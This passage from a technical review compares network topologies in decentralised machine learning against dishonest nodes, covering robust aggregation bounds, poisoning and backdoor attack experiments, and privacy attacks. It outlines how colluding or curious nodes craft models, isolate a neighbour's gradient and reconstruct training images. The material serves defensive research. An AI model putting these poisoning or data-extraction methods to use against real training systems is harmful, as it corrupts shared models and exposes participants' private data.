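Trimming does better here only because the false value is so extreme. If the dishonest node reports 6.9, its difference of 1.9 is no longer the largest in magnitude, and trimming may drop the honest −2 instead. If it does, the remaining differences add up to 3.9 and move the node to 5.65. Clipping leaves all five differences unchanged, and the node moves to 5.32. The guarantee for clipping is twice as strong because, under trimming, a dishonest node can both push out an honest report and have its own counted.

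A node measures the length of the difference between its model and a neighbour's across all parameters together, so it drops or shortens the neighbour's contribution as a whole. In a fully connected network with equal weights, the trimming rule is the same as nearest-neighbour averaging, in which a node averages only the models closest to its own. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (Farhadkhani, 2025) combines this rule with momentum in a method called MoNNA.

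### The breakdown limit

Whether Gaucher and colleagues can guarantee progress depends on two quantities. The first, b, is the largest total weight of dishonest neighbours next to any honest node, or the largest number of them if every link has weight 1. It measures how strongly dishonest nodes can push the honest nodes apart. The second is the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, which measures how strongly averaging pulls the honest nodes together in the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly. It is small when the honest nodes are nearly split in two.

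Gaucher and colleagues prove that no guarantee based on these two quantities can hold for any algorithm unless:

**algebraic connectivity of the honest part > 2b**

The proof uses three cliques of equal size, A, B and C. Each node has k links to each of the other two cliques. All the nodes in one clique are dishonest, but the honest nodes do not know which one.

Suppose the nodes in A hold 0, those in B report 0 and those in C report 1. The nodes in A cannot determine whether B or C is dishonest. If C is dishonest, the honest nodes in A and B already agree, so an algorithm that guarantees progress must leave them at 0. Nodes in A must therefore keep their value whenever one of the other cliques reports the same value.

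Now suppose that the nodes in A and B are honest, and that those in A hold the value 0 and those in B hold 1. The nodes in C report 0 to A and 1 to B. Each honest clique then receives its own value from C and keeps it, so the honest nodes' values never get closer. In this network, b equals k and the algebraic connectivity of the honest part is 2k. Larger cliques give every node more honest neighbours but do not change b or the algebraic connectivity.

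In a fully connected network with unit weights, the algebraic connectivity of the honest part equals the number of honest nodes. The condition then requires more than twice as many honest nodes as dishonest ones, which matches the classical limit that less than one third of all nodes can be dishonest.

Clipping reaches this limit only if the clipping length is set using knowledge of which neighbours are honest, and it is an open question whether a practical rule can reach it. The clipping rule described above needs an algebraic connectivity of more than 4b, and trimming needs more than 8b. In a fully connected network, clipping therefore withstands any share of dishonest nodes below one fifth. Earlier guarantees were far weaker. Under one from Wu, Chen and Ling (2023), a fully connected network would need at least 64 honest nodes to withstand one dishonest node.

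The next table applies these conditions to 16-node networks with unit weights. Its figures follow from the definitions. With one dishonest node, the algebraic connectivity must exceed 2 to satisfy the theoretical limit and 4 to satisfy the condition for clipping.

| 16-node network | Links | Algebraic connectivity of the honest part, one dishonest node | Dishonest nodes allowed by the limit | Dishonest nodes covered by clipping |
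|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 120 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Two groups of eight, with all links between the groups | 64 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Two cliques of eight, one link across per node | 64 | 1.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Torus (4 × 4) | 32 | 1.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Star, outer node dishonest | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Star, hub dishonest | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fully connected network, five dishonest nodes leave 11 honest ones, which is more than 2 × 5. Six leave only 10, which is less than 2 × 6. Clipping covers three dishonest nodes, because the remaining 13 are more than 4 × 3, but it does not cover four.

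The ring misses the requirement by a factor of nearly 50 because its honest nodes form a line, whose two halves are joined by only one link. On the star, the honest nodes form a smaller star if an outer node is dishonest, with an algebraic connectivity that is always 1, but they have no links to each other if the hub is dishonest.

Metropolis–Hastings weights would give the same results, because they are the same on every link within each of these networks. A dishonest node can lie about its degree, but it cannot make an honest neighbour with degree d give it a weight above 1/(d + 1).

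### Why density alone is not enough

Two networks in the table have the same density and eight neighbours per node, but one withstands two dishonest nodes and the other withstands none. The more robust network has two groups of eight nodes, and each node links to every node in the other group and to none in its own. In the less robust network, each node links to the seven others in its clique and to one node outside it.

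The two cliques are equally weak whatever their size, even though larger cliques have many more links. The Laplacian replaces each node's value with the sum of its differences from its neighbours' values. If all the nodes are honest, with value 1 in one clique and −1 in the other, the differences within a clique are 0 and the difference across the cliques is 2 or −2, so the Laplacian doubles every value. The algebraic connectivity is therefore 2 for cliques of two or more nodes. The condition would require more than 2 even if each of these honest nodes had just one dishonest neighbour outside the cliques.

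The spectral gap does not distinguish the two networks either. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, both have a gap of 0.22, so gossip averaging is equally fast on both by this measure. But the slowest pattern has an eigenvalue of 7/9 in the two cliques and −7/9 in the other network. The negative eigenvalue means that the two groups overshoot and swap sides in each round, which smaller steps prevent. The two cliques are genuinely slow to approach each other, and dishonest nodes can hold them apart.

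Extra links between honest nodes never lower the algebraic connectivity or the r-robustness of the honest part, but a link to a dishonest node can raise b. Six dishonest nodes in a fully connected network of 16 are too many, because every honest node has all six as neighbours. If the ten honest nodes all linked to one another but each had only one dishonest neighbour, the honest part's algebraic connectivity would still be 10, while 2b would fall from 12 to 2. An operator who cannot tell which nodes are dishonest cannot arrange this deliberately. Gaucher and colleagues note that a network that meets the condition when the dishonest nodes are well spread may fail it when an attacker chooses their positions.

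Filtering may still work on a network that fails the condition. As Gaucher and colleagues point out, their theorem shows only that there is some network with the same values on which every algorithm fails. A different measure of the network could support a better guarantee.

In the 3-robust network with 43 links, the last node has three links, so if one leads to a dishonest node, it has two honest neighbours left. Unless the honest nodes are fully connected, their algebraic connectivity cannot exceed the smallest number of honest neighbours any of them has, so here it is at most 2 and the condition fails. LeBlanc and colleagues' filter still brings the honest nodes to agreement on single numbers. The two results are compatible because agreeing on some value within the honest range is easier than moving closer to the honest mean.

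The limits in the table also assume that every message arrives. A dishonest node can stall neighbours that wait for its message, so a node should continue once at most b of the messages it expects are missing. Some of the missing messages may come from honest nodes. By Gaucher and colleagues' analysis, allowing for this raises the factor for clipping from 4 to about 6.8, which lowers the limit for the fully connected network from three dishonest nodes to two.

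### How bias builds up over repeated rounds

Even with filtering, dishonest nodes can shift the honest nodes' mean a little in each round. Later rounds cannot undo the shift, because the nodes keep no record of the original mean. The possible shift in a round is proportional to how much the honest nodes still disagree. As they come closer to agreeing, the shifts become smaller, and their total stays finite.

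On a dense network, the honest nodes reach agreement quickly, so bias has little time to build up. A sparse network needs more rounds, and each round adds more bias. The next table shows how large the difference can be, using Gaucher and colleagues' bounds for clipping on 16-node networks with one dishonest node. Both columns are multiples of the initial average squared distance between the honest models and their mean.

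| Network | Error left after one round, at most | Squared shift of the mean after many rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| Two groups of eight, with all links between the groups | 0.80 | 24 |

These are upper limits, and actual shifts can be much smaller. But the guarantee that a single round reduces the error does not hold over many rounds. The nodes may end up agreeing almost perfectly on a model that is further from the honest mean than their initial models were.

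Each gradient step adds new disagreement between nodes, so the bias keeps entering. Gaucher and colleagues' bound on the remaining gradient still falls towards zero over time if the nodes hold similar data, but if their data differ, a part proportional to ζ²/γ² remains however long training lasts. Here ζ² measures the difference between the nodes' data, and γ is the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network divided by the largest eigenvalue of that part's Laplacian. This ratio is small on large sparse networks.

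Filtering several times between gradient steps reduces this permanent part to roughly δ·ζ²/γ, where δ is 4b divided by the algebraic connectivity. The improvement is greatest when there are few dishonest nodes, but each extra round of filtering requires another exchange of models.

Identifying the dishonest nodes could remove the permanent error. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) proposes a statistical way to identify them. If honest nodes cut all their links to dishonest ones, ordinary training can continue as long as the honest nodes still form a connected network. A 16-node ring with one dishonest node would become a line of 15 nodes, but a star would lose all its links if the hub were dishonest.

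### Correcting for different data on sparse networks

Methods such as D² and the closely related Exact Diffusion correct for the drift that arises when nodes hold different data, which makes them less sensitive to the topology. According to Li, Cao and Song in *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks* (ICML 2026), adding a robust aggregation rule directly to these methods can make errors accumulate. The methods carry a correction over from round to round, so an error that passes the filter once can keep affecting later rounds.

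Their method, BRED, combines Exact Diffusion with robust aggregation but scales down each update to the correction, which limits the accumulation. It mainly shortens the transient time, the number of rounds before topology stops dominating the bound. If the share of dishonest nodes is small, BRED's transient time grows as one over the square of the spectral gap, compared with one over the sixth power for earlier robust versions of decentralised SGD. Halving the gap therefore multiplies the transient time by 4 instead of 64.

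When the dishonest share is larger, the transient time added by dishonest nodes becomes important. This added time grows with the square of their share and, without momentum, still with the sixth power of one over the gap. BRED-M, a version with momentum, reduces the sixth power to the fourth, so halving the gap multiplies the added time by 16.

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher et al., 2026) also builds a robust algorithm around such corrections, but proves convergence only for averaging, without gradient steps. Faster convergence does not raise the number of dishonest nodes a network can withstand. The three-clique argument applies to any algorithm, so a sparse network that fails the condition needs more links between its honest nodes, or a guarantee based on a different property.

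## Have denser networks proved safer in attack tests?

Denser networks have usually withstood attacks better in tests where nodes average everything they receive. Results are mixed when nodes filter what they receive, and one coordinated attack did the most damage on fully connected networks.

### The same attacks on three topologies

In *DART*, Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024) trained ten nodes with similar data for ten rounds on a ring, a star and a fully connected network. They poisoned between 10% and 90% of the nodes and measured the average F1 score of the honest ones. They used three attacks. In label flipping, a poisoned node replaces all its training labels with random ones. In sample poisoning, it adds noise to its images, and in model poisoning, it adds noise to its model before sending it.

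With plain averaging, the fully connected network scored higher than the ring in all 27 comparisons with up to half of the nodes poisoned, which covered three datasets, three attacks and three shares of poisoned nodes. Its lead was clearest on MNIST with half of the nodes flipping labels, where it scored 82.7%, the star 46.8% and the ring 42.3%.

Some of the other leads are weak evidence that denser networks are safer. With plain averaging, one node sending noisy models pushed scores below 2% on all three networks for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so any lead there was less than two percentage points. The ring also learns more slowly without any attack. With one label-flipping node, it scored 64.0% on CIFAR-10, against 72.9% for the fully connected network. In a similar test without attackers, Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized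 FL with Non-IID Data*, measured 66.0% for the ring and 72.9% for the fully connected network, so the attack does not explain most of that gap.

The DART study also varied density more gradually, using small-world networks with an average of two, four, six or eight neighbours per node. Under all three attacks, the networks with eight neighbours did best and those with two did worst. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that a node with more neighbours gives less weight to a malicious neighbour.

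Density helped less against backdoors. When 30% of the nodes were poisoned and nodes used plain averaging, the backdoor's success rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower in the fully connected network than in the ring. Topology made less difference when more than half of the nodes were poisoned.

### Why a filter can work better on a ring

Feng and colleagues conclude that standard filters also work better in dense networks, but their results only partly support this. When nodes used the median rule, which sets each parameter to the middle value among those a node has, the ring beat the fully connected network in 17 of the same 27 comparisons. The next table gives F1 scores under label flipping.

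| Rule and data | Share of nodes poisoned | Fully connected | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 68.4% | 70.5% | 24.5% |
| Median, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 12.5% | 63.7% | 36.7% |
| Median, Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 55.9% | 55.0% | 77.6% |
| Median, MNIST | 50% | 75.3% | 86.8% | 67.9% |
| Krum, MNIST | 30% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 95.0% |
| Krum, MNIST | 50% | 47.4% | 1.2% | 94.5% |
| Krum, MNIST | 70% | 30.5% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

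The ring has a large lead on CIFAR-10 only when half of the nodes are poisoned. The median protects a node as long as more than half of the models it combines, including its own, are honest. In a fully connected network, every node combines the same models, so all honest nodes lose this protection once half of the models are poisoned. In a sparse network, some honest nodes happen to have mostly honest neighbours, so the median still protects them.

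The next table applies this to 16 nodes, with the dishonest nodes placed at random. It shows the expected share of honest nodes that have no honest majority, calculated by counting the possible placements.

| Dishonest nodes out of 16 | Fully connected | Four neighbours per node | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| 5 | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| 8 | 100% | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 59% | 43% |

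A fully connected network protects all of its honest nodes if fewer than half of the nodes are poisoned, and none of them otherwise. With five of ten nodes poisoned, as in the DART study, every honest node in a fully connected network would lack an honest majority among itself and its neighbours, compared with 28% of honest nodes on a ring. These shares apply only at the start of training, because a node without an honest majority can pass the corruption on.

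Other results are too erratic for firm conclusions. Krum, which adopts the received model closest to the others, failed on the MNIST ring with 30% and 50% of the nodes poisoned but scored 94.3% with 70%. A defence should not work better against more attackers, so the attackers' positions or chance probably decided the outcome. On CIFAR-10 with a single label-flipping node, trimmed averaging scored about 2% on all three topologies, while unfiltered averaging scored 63% to 73%. This suggests a problem with the filter's settings rather than the topology.

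Topology made almost no difference to Sentinel, a defence in which each node evaluates the models it receives by their similarity to its own model and their error on its own data. It scored between 64% and 69% on CIFAR-10 on all three networks, whatever the attack and the share of poisoned nodes. When nine of the ten nodes were poisoned, almost all of the remaining honest node's score must have come from its own data. Scores in this range are therefore roughly what a node achieves alone, and Sentinel did not do much better when nine of the nodes were honest.

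### A coordinated attack reverses the ranking

In *DMPA*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the same three topologies with ten nodes and similar data. Four nodes were dishonest and shared their models with each other to design what they sent. The researchers tested three older attacks (LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum) and their own, DMPA, against plain averaging, the median, trimmed averaging and Krum.

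Under the older attacks, the fully connected network had the highest F1 score in 29 of 36 combinations of dataset, rule and attack. Under DMPA, it came first in only 3 of 12, compared with 6 for the star and 3 for the ring. The next table shows the reversal on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Attack | Fully connected | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Min-Max | 74.1% | 44.1% | 64.1% |
| Plain averaging | DMPA | 1.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% |
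| Median | Min-Max | 67.9% | 42.1% | 66.5% |
| Median | DMPA | 4.5% | 31.4% | 49.0% |
| Trimmed average | Min-Max | 73.4% | 40.0% | 63.7% |
| Trimmed average | DMPA | 1.7% | 30.6% | 19.4% |
| Krum | Min-Max | 62.6% | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Krum | DMPA | 57.0% | 43.4% | 56.9% |

Under the Min-Max attack, the fully connected network with plain averaging scored about as well as similar networks do without an attack. DMPA pushed the fully connected network below 10% in five of the 12 combinations, the ring in one and the star in none. A likely reason is that every honest node in a fully connected network receives all four crafted models in every round, so if those models get past the filter on one node, they get past it on all of them. Feng and colleagues suggest that the ring's longer paths shield some honest nodes.

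The ring also leaves fewer filters to choose from. On MNIST, the median and trimmed averaging gave the ring identical scores under all four attacks. Each node on the ring has only three models to combine, including its own, so dropping the highest and lowest values leaves the median.

The star network's good results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the four dishonest nodes were placed in only one arrangement, which cannot test both an honest hub and a dishonest one.

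### Dishonest hubs in larger networks

In larger networks, the positions of dishonest nodes can matter more than their number. In *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024) trained 128 nodes on 250 MNIST images each. The dishonest nodes sent random parameters, and the honest ones filtered the models they received using Krum or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance from those models).

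When the dishonest nodes had random positions, accuracy with Krum fell from 95% to 87% with 30% of the nodes dishonest and to 12% with 60%. The results were nearly the same in small-world and scale-free networks, and for both filters. The researchers then made the best-connected nodes of the scale-free network dishonest:

| Dishonest nodes | Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected 5% | 95% | 97% |
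| Best-connected 15% | 89% | 89% |
| Best-connected 25% | 5% | 15% |

Dishonest nodes therefore did far more damage when they were 25% of the network in central positions than when they were 30% in random ones. How well the filters work depends on the share of dishonest models that each node receives, and hubs send their models to many nodes. The best-connected quarter of this network holds about two fifths of all link ends, by a rough estimate from the formula for how such networks grow. When those nodes are dishonest, some honest nodes have mostly dishonest neighbours, although three quarters of the network is honest.

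Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that leading robust rules are not resilient in large networks that are not fully connected. But they did not test a fully connected network of 128 nodes for comparison, and a dishonest majority of 60% would probably defeat these rules on any topology. The failure with 25% dishonest nodes is better evidence, since every node in a fully connected network would still receive mostly honest models.

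They also found the small-world network more robust than the scale-free one, but they report its accuracy inconsistently. They first say that accuracy was 78% with Krum and 80% with the geometric median when 27% of the nodes were dishonest and in strategic positions, but later say that it exceeded 90% under the same conditions.

Gabrielli and Tolomei likewise found that dishonest nodes in high-exposure positions still did damage when honest nodes used robust aggregation. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that they shared no method for choosing the dishonest nodes. Some studies picked them at random, some attached extra nodes to an honest network, and one took the last nodes on its list.

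### When plain averaging beats a robust rule

A robust rule can do more harm than good if the bad nodes have wrong labels but otherwise follow the rules. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, derived the error that remains after long training in this case. They measure it as the squared gradient of the honest nodes' average loss. Up to constant factors, the results are:

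**weighted mean: δ²·A²**

**best robust rule that follows the majority: δₘₐₓ²·ξ²**

Here δ is the share of poisoned nodes in the whole network, and δₘₐₓ is the largest share of poisoned models among the models any honest node combines, counting its own. A is the limit on how far a poisoned node's gradient can be from the honest average, and ξ is the same limit for an honest node's gradient. When nodes hold very different data, A and ξ are about the same size, so the comparison depends on δ and δₘₐₓ.

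Topology affects δₘₐₓ but not δ. If one of 16 nodes is poisoned, δ is 1/16 on every network. δₘₐₓ is also 1/16 in the fully connected network, but it is 1/3 on the ring and 1/2 on a star with a poisoned hub. By these formulas, a robust rule on the ring would leave an error (16/3)² ≈ 28 times as large as the weighted mean's. Two of the rules that Peng and colleagues study, FABA and IOS, lose their guarantee when δₘₐₓ reaches 1/3.

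The weighted mean's final error doesn't depend on topology when the weights are doubly stochastic, as the proof assumes. The result would not hold for equal neighbourhood weights, which give a poisoned hub extra influence.

The proof that robust rules cannot avoid their error compares two situations. In the first, all honest nodes hold data with label 1 and the poisoned nodes hold label 2. In the second, two honest nodes hold label 2 and all other nodes, including the poisoned ones, hold label 1. Every node receives the same mix of models in both situations, so a rule that follows the majority gives the same result and ignores honest data in the second.

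Peng and colleagues tested this with ten nodes, one of which reversed its labels, so that on MNIST a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. They compared three networks:

- In the dense "two-castle" network, at most one ninth of the models that an honest node combined were poisoned.
- On a line, the poisoned node separated the honest nodes into two parts.
- In a "fan", the poisoned node had links to all the others, which otherwise formed a line.

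When each node held different classes of MNIST or CIFAR-100, the weighted mean was the most accurate rule on the line and the fan, where several robust rules lost much of their accuracy. It was also among the best on the two-castle network. When nodes held similar data, all rules did well on the two-castle network and the line, and robust rules such as IOS did better than the weighted mean on the fan.

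A test on the two-castle network with a larger model and Tiny ImageNet also limits the claim. The weighted mean did worse than the robust rules when data were similar or mildly different, and came second to one robust rule when data differed strongly. Plain averaging is therefore a good choice only if the data differ strongly and the bad nodes do nothing worse than use wrong labels. A node that sends crafted models can make A arbitrarily large.

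### Changing links during training

Nodes can also defend themselves by changing their neighbours. In Feng and colleagues' link-changing method, each node scores the models it receives by their similarity to its own model and their loss on its validation data. It then clusters the scores and, if it finds more than one cluster, sets a threshold between them. The node drops neighbours whose scores fall on the worse side of the threshold and links to other nodes with good scores.

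Model similarity alone is not enough to identify attackers reliably when nodes hold different data. In a small test with similar data, two honest models had a cosine similarity of 0.75, while an honest model and a label-flipped one had about 0.5. With different data, the values were 0.59 and 0.54.

The researchers tested the method with ten nodes that held different data and started in a ring, a star or a fully connected network. With 70% of the nodes flipping labels, nodes that changed their links scored above 90% on MNIST, 80% on Fashion-MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10. Nodes using the standard rules scored below 20% in the fully connected network. The method also withstood noisy models. Switching between aggregation rules without changing links brought no clear benefit.

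Part of the gain probably has little to do with security. On CIFAR-10, the link-changing nodes scored higher under attack than the 58.4% that a fixed, fully connected network reached with plain averaging and no attackers. Feng and colleagues explain this by nodes' tendency to link to others with similar data. In a larger test with 20 nodes, 30% of them poisoned, the CIFAR-10 scores were only about 50%.

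Changing links worked less well against backdoor attacks, which succeeded more often as the share of poisoned nodes rose. A backdoored model resembles an honest one and performs well on ordinary data, so its score does not stand out.

The starting topology matters less with this method because nodes replace their links. But like random partner changes, the method may not work where links are fixed, because a node can only score a potential neighbour if it can obtain that neighbour's model.

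### Asking other neighbours to confirm a backdoor

Neighbours can help one another find backdoors because they all receive the same attacker's model. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, use this in a defence called ARGUS. In each round, an honest node does the following:

1. It searches each model it receives for a small image pattern that makes the model give one particular answer.
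2. If it finds such a pattern, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found in the same model.
3. It rejects the model if at least κ of them report a similar pattern, where κ is a number set in advance.
4. It stops using a neighbour's models altogether after repeated rejections.

The second step is necessary because models from honest nodes can also look suspicious. A node whose data come mostly from one class sends a model that favours that class. Different neighbours find different, random-looking patterns in such a model, whereas a real backdoor leads them to similar ones. When nodes had strongly different data, this step reduced the share of all received models that they rejected from 82% to 14%.

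The main experiments used 16 nodes with three neighbours each. With one attacker and no defence, the backdoor eventually worked on more than 60% of test images on average, and on more than 80% at the attacker's direct neighbours. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with two attackers and moderately different data. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several models, and the ideal defence is one where the attackers' identities are known.

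| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 72.4% |
| Clipping, from Syros and colleagues | 38.4% | 24.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 47.4% | 15.1% |
| ARGUS | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| Ideal defence | 54.7% | 0.1% |

ARGUS needs every node to have at least κ + 1 honest neighbours, and κ has to be high enough that attackers cannot confirm a false alarm about an honest node. Both requirements favour denser networks. On a 16-node star, the hub is an outer node's only neighbour, so no other node can confirm the hub's suspicion about it. On a ring, one other node can confirm a suspicion, and in a fully connected network 14 can. Denser networks also give each node more work, because it has to search every model it receives.

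Biswas and colleagues report that the ARGUS defence kept backdoor success below 7% in all their settings, including other topologies. Three neighbours per node were enough in the main tests, so ARGUS does not require a very dense network.

### Results by attack and defence

Most tests that compare topologies directly use ten nodes and ten rounds, and they mainly cover the extremes of ring, star and full connection. They give little guidance on whether a network with a filter should have, say, four or eight neighbours per node. They are also too small to separate the effect of density from the effect of where the dishonest nodes are.

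| Attack | Defence | Topology that did best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels or noisy images, up to half of the nodes | Plain averaging | Fully connected | Feng and colleagues, *DART*: ahead of the ring in all 18 comparisons |
| Random labels, half of the nodes | Median | Ring on two datasets, star on one | Feng and colleagues, *DART*: ten nodes, erratic scores |
| Backdoor, 30% of the nodes | Plain averaging | Fully connected, by a small margin over the ring | Feng and colleagues, *DART*: three datasets |
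| LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum, 40% of the nodes | Plain averaging and three filters | Fully connected | Feng and colleagues, *DMPA*: first in 29 of 36 combinations |
| DMPA, 40% of the nodes | Plain averaging and three filters | Star in half of the cases, otherwise mixed | Feng and colleagues, *DMPA*: fully connected network below 10% in five of 12 |
| Random models from the best-connected nodes | Krum or geometric median | Unclear | Bhattacharya and colleagues: 128 nodes, no fully connected comparison |
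| Reversed labels, very different data | Weighted mean | No lasting difference expected | Peng and colleagues: proof, and tests on three networks |
| Reversed labels, very different data | Robust rules | Dense two-castle network | Peng and colleagues: large losses on the line and the fan |
| Flipped labels or noisy models | Changing links | Unclear, since the links change | Feng and colleagues: mostly ten nodes |
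| Backdoor, two of 16 nodes | Checks by neighbours | Denser in theory, no ranking in the main tests | Biswas and colleagues: three neighbours per node |

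## Does a denser network expose more private data?

Each added link lets one more node see a model, but it can also mix that model with more data from elsewhere, which makes it less revealing. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether neighbours receive whole models, pieces of models or only sums. The attackers considered here want to find out what data other nodes hold, not to disrupt training. They usually follow the protocol but study what they receive.

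### What a neighbour can learn from a model

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a node's training data. Training lowers a model's error on the training examples, so an unusually low error on a record suggests that it was one of them. If the node is a hospital, this could reveal that a certain person was a patient there.

Gradient inversion approximately reconstructs a node's training data. The node computes its gradient from a batch of data, so an attacker who has the gradient can search for artificial images that would produce nearly the same gradient. This tends to work better when the batch is small.

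On the 16-node ring, two other nodes see each node's model and can try these attacks, compared with 15 in the fully connected network. In a server star, only the server sees individual models, and the other nodes see just the average.

### Why sparse and dense networks both leak

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) argues that decentralised training offers no privacy advantage over federated learning. Sparse networks leak private data because models mix poorly. Adding connections improves the mixing but also leaks private data, because each node gets more information about the others.

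Averaging dilutes a model at every link it crosses, so until the nodes' models agree, each one mostly reflects its own node's data and that of close neighbours. In one example, a line of five nodes, a change in the fifth node's model reaches the first at 1/54 of its size. More links reduce this problem.

But more links also help a curious node to isolate a neighbour's gradient. To do so, it has to know the model the neighbour started the round with. In a fully connected network with equal weights, all nodes start from the same mean. If that mean is 3, the learning rate is 0.1 and a node sends 15, its gradient must be (3 − 15)/0.1 = −120. In general, a curious node can calculate a neighbour's starting model if it is also linked to all of that neighbour's other neighbours, because it then received the same models as the neighbour in the previous round. With this method, Pasquini and colleagues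 reconstructed images from batches of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures.

The next table applies the condition to 16-node networks.

| Node under attack | Nodes that see its model | Neighbours that can isolate its gradient alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any node, fully connected | 15 | all 15 |
| Any node, ring | 2 | none |
| Hub, star | 15 | none |
| Outer node, star | 1 | the hub |

An outer node of the star is observed only by the hub, but the hub can isolate its gradient in every round. On the ring, a curious node does not see the model of its neighbour's other neighbour, so it would need a second curious node to supply that model. This protection does not apply in the first round if all nodes start from the same model, or once the nodes' copies have converged, because any neighbour then knows the model from which a node starts the round. D-Cliques makes the attack even easier, since nodes send their gradients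 directly to the other members of their clique.

The attacker can infer some of the network's links from the models it receives, so it does not need a map of the network. It averages different groups of the models it received in the previous round and finds the group whose average is closest to a neighbour's new model. If the attacker is linked to all of that neighbour's other neighbours, the closest match identifies them.

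An attacker that also sends crafted models can learn more. In an echo attack, it sends a neighbour's own contribution back, which makes the neighbour's model overfit its own data. This attack is weaker against nodes with many neighbours. However, an attacker linked to all of a node's neighbours can send the node a model that cancels theirs in the average. This lets it replace the node's model with one designed to make the next gradient reveal more about the node's data.

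Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no topology protects a node from a curious neighbour as well as federated learning protects it from a curious participant. This comparison assumes that participants can trust the server, which sees every participant's individual model. Without that trust, the server is a very powerful observer. In a fully connected network every node is such an observer, while in a ring no node is unless nodes collude.

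The argument has not settled the matter. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside other studies that use information theory to argue that decentralised training does have a privacy advantage.

### Measurements when neighbours receive whole models

Pasquini and colleagues tested a membership inference attack on 36 nodes with similar data, giving each node 3, 6, 12 or 24 random neighbours. The attack became less accurate as neighbours increased. Across their main tests, it worked better in decentralised training than in federated learning while the nodes' models still differed, even when the models fitted new data about as well as their training data. Once the models matched, the two approaches leaked about the same amount.

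In another test, the attacker subtracted the average of its other neighbours' models from the model a node had sent, to isolate what was specific to that node. This worked best when the nodes' copies of the model were close together but not yet equal. When they were far apart, the average was a poor estimate of what the other nodes had contributed, and attacking the model directly worked better.

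*Topology-Aware Privacy Amplification in Decentralized Learning* (Tomassen, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that when neighbours received whole models, topology made almost no difference to how well they could tell which images a node had trained on. The experiments used 100 nodes with about 400 CIFAR-100 images each. The attack score is the chance that a neighbour's attack ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The most successful neighbour scored 0.99 on average on the ring, 0.98 on the star and the grid, and 0.97 in the fully connected network.

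Differences in local training probably explain the conflict. The nodes in Pasquini and colleagues' tests took one gradient step between exchanges, which leaves a model close to the average it started from. Tomassen's nodes made full passes over their data, which held only about four images per class. Each node could therefore memorise its images just before sending its model, however well the models had mixed earlier.

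Tomassen also describes earlier work by Touat and colleagues, who found that fast-mixing networks offer a better balance between privacy and accuracy. They recommend changing the links during training, especially in large, sparse networks.

### Sending models in pieces

Density helped much more when nodes sent only pieces of their models. In one method Tomassen tested, a node with d neighbours splits each part of its model into d pieces and sends each neighbour a different one. The pieces change from round to round. With 16 nodes, a node in a fully connected network would send each neighbour about 1/15 of its model, and a node in a ring would send each neighbour half. An outer node in a star would still send its whole model to the hub.

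The next table shows the results for 100 nodes. Accuracy is the share of test images whose correct class was among the model's five best guesses.

| Network | Attack score, whole models | Attack score, pieces | Accuracy, whole models | Accuracy, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.99 | 0.97 | 42.9% | 41.6% |
| Star | 0.98 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 27.4% |
| Grid | 0.98 | 0.87 | 46.4% | 44.1% |
| Fully connected | 0.97 | 0.61 | 49.2% | 46.4% |

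In the star, exposure varied widely between nodes, which the average doesn't show. When nodes shared pieces of their models, the attack scored 0.61 against the hub but almost 1 against the outer nodes. Accuracy fell sharply, probably because each outer node received only about a hundredth of the hub's model per round and so learned little from the others. On the grid, corner nodes with two neighbours were also more exposed than interior nodes with four (0.96 compared with 0.84).

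The size of the pieces matters more than the links. Tomassen compared splitting each model by its node's degree with splitting every model into a fixed number of pieces. On a random network with about eight neighbours per node, eight fixed pieces gave an attack score of 0.70 and an accuracy of about 47%, while splitting by degree gave 0.73 and 45%. With 128 fixed pieces, the attack score fell to 0.56, but accuracy also dropped to 32%.

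Adding random noise during local training protected the data better but lowered accuracy more. With noise alone, the attack did no better than guessing, and accuracy fell to 23%. Combining pieces with noise, and adding more noise at nodes with few neighbours, gave an attack score of 0.53 and an accuracy of 30%.

The tests assume that a curious node uses only the pieces from one round and does not collude. In practice, a neighbour could store different pieces over several rounds and combine them, although they would come from different stages of training. In a dense network, colluding neighbours could also reassemble much of the model in a single round.

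### Hiding individual models in sums

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to give each node the sum or average of its neighbours' models without showing it the individual ones. In a fully connected network, every node sees only the overall average, as a participant in federated learning does. In a sparse network, the average covers few nodes and reveals more about each of them, so Pasquini and colleagues say that matching the privacy of federated learning requires a fully connected network. Every node would then carry as much traffic as a central server, plus the overhead of the cryptography.

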